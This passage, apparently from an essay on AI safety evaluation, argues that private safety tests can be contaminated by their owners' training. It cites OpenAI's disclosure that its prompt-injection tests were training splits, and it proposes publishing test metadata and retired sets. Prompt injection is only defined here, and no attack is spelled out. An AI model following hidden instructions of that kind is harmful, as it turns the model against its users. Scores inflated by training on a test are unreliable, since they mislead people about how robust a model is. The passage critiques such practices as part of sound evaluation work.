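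But keeping a test private protects it only from other developers, since the company that owns it can still train on the same or similar material. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI discloses that both of its tests for prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material that the model reads) were splits of data it had used for training, and so don't measure how well the model handles new attacks. Outsiders would not have known this without the disclosure. A test built around a company's own past failures is especially likely to have this problem, because its engineers most want to fix those cases.

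MLCommons avoids part of the dilemma with AILuminate because it keeps the official prompts secret but does not train the models. Readers have to trust MLCommons, but it has less to gain from a high score than a developer does.

Developers could also publish more about private tests without revealing prompts still in use, such as the number of items, how closely the judge agrees with human reviewers, and an anonymous table of which models failed which items. Outsiders could use that table to estimate item difficulty and find categories in which a few prompts cause most of the failures.

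Retired tests are easier to share, because training on a test does little damage once the developer has stopped using it to measure progress. OpenAI could give outside researchers its old standard set, on which o1 scored 1, along with the labels and grading instructions, leaving out any prompts that are hazardous or private in themselves. The researchers could then check whether the near-perfect scores reflected safe models, easy prompts or a lenient judge.
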